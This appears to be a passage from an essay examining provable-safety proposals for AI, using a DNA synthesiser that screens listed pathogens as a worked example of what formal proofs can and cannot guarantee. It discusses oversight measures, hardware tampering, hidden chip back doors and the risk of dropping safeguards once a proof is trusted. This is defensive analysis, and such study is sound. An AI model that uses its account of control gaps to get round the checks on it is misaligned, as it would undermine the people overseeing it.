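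This removes much of the old objection about labour, but it makes the remaining human work more important. Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of her programme therefore develops ways for people to examine these, such as having AI look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Tegmark and Omohundro had also wanted people rather than AI to write the proof checker, but by 2026 Claude had written one, con-leche.

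Finally, some AI failures may leave nobody able to repair the system, an objection Parnas had also made to missile defence. One example would be an AI system that helped someone release a deadly virus. This risk is a good reason both to want strong evidence beforehand and to avoid relying on a single proof whose premises might be false.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept both points. They recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong, keeping a trustworthy backup, and approving the system for only a limited time. These measures address the 1979 warning that people who trust a proof will remove their safeguards. ARIA's aims are less reassuring, because it hopes that guarantees will let AI work in areas that now require constant human oversight. The officers who doubted the moonrise warning in 1960 provided that kind of oversight.

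### A DNA synthesiser that refuses listed pathogens

Both proposals use an example that raises several of these problems at once, the DNA synthesiser, which is a machine that builds strands of DNA from the four chemical units A, C, G and T. Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines not to operate without a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues list synthesisers "that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the tasks that need no complex specification. But later in the paper they describe a much more ambitious system that would verify that any given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit.

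Dickson attacked the ambitious version of the proposal, and a reader of Dickson's essay objected that the real proposal was narrower. Parts of the paper support each reading. The narrower version is the better test of proof, because proof is more likely to succeed there.

Suppose a manufacturer stores a list of forbidden stretches of DNA in the machine. Real stretches would be much longer, but let one of them be the invented sequence ATGGCCTA. The program compares each run of eight letters in an order with the list. For the order CCATGGCCTA there are three runs:

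| Starting position | Run of eight letters | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CCATGGCC | No |
| 2 | CATGGCCT | No |
| 3 | ATGGCCTA | Yes |

The loop invariant is that no run the program has checked so far is on the list. If the program reaches the end of the order, the invariant shows that the order contains no forbidden run. If a programming mistake made the loop stop one position early, the program would approve this order, but the proof would fail because the last run would remain unchecked.

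The proof would not reveal a mistake in the specification itself. DNA normally has two strands, with A opposite T and C opposite G, and cells read the two strands in opposite directions. The partner of ATGGCCTA is therefore TAGGCCAT, and anyone who has one strand can use it to make the other. If the specification mentioned only the first sequence, the machine could supply the second and still be "provably" correct. A proof checker could not detect this omission, which a biologist would notice at once.

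Another problem is that a machine can satisfy a specification that only forbids things by refusing every order. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this in their ambitious version by also requiring the system to accept useful sequences.

The program is only one of the layers between the list and the laboratory.

| Layer | What has to be true | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence list | It includes every pathogen that people meant to forbid | Measurement of each listed sequence; assumption that experts listed the right ones |
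| Matching rule | Nobody can make a listed pathogen from DNA that the rule permits | Measurement on known variants; assumption about the rest |
| Screening program | It rejects every order that breaks the rule | Proof |
| Compiler and processor | They carry out the program as written | Proof of the compiler and chip design, if someone supplies it; assumption that the factory followed the design |
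| Valves and chemicals | The machine makes the approved strand and nothing else | Measurement |
| This particular machine | It matches the one in the proof, and nobody has altered it or its list | Measurement, through inspection and tamper sensors; assumption that they catch every change |
| Laboratory | Users do not obtain or assemble the pathogen in some other way | Assumption |

The measured layers can be very reliable, but measurement does not give the certainty that "provably cannot" suggests. If engineers check 3,000 strands and all match their orders, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the machine gets fewer than one strand in 1,000 wrong. That estimate holds only if customers use the machine much as the engineers did, which someone trying to defeat it will not do.

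Tegmark and Omohundro consider physical attacks on hardware. They propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys, and they discuss a malicious chip design in which a hidden component slowly stores charge until it opens a back door. They want to prove that a device can detect every physically possible attack. Such a proof would need a complete list of physical attacks, and the row hammer and Spectre attacks surprised people who thought they understood their hardware.

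An accurate version of the narrower claim might be: "If the hardware works as described and nobody has tampered with it, this machine will never make a strand that contains a listed sequence or its partner." Such a machine would be useful because a thief who took over the laboratory's computer could not simply order a listed virus, however capable the AI system helping him. The manufacturer could also add new sequences to the list without changing the program, so the proof would still hold.

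The ambitious version would replace the list with a model of how DNA causes disease. A verifier could still prove that the program followed the model, but the model would rest on measurements that biologists have mostly not made. Hatfield-Dodds estimated that proving a sequence safe for humans would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That figure is rhetorical, and AI may shorten the wait considerably. But he was right that the missing knowledge is about biology, and no theorem prover can deduce it from what people know now.

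Even the narrower machine cannot control the last layer, because its owner might buy a second synthesiser that has no screening program. The theorem about the first would still be true. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for a global industry standard for such hardware, which governments and manufacturers would have to agree to and enforce.
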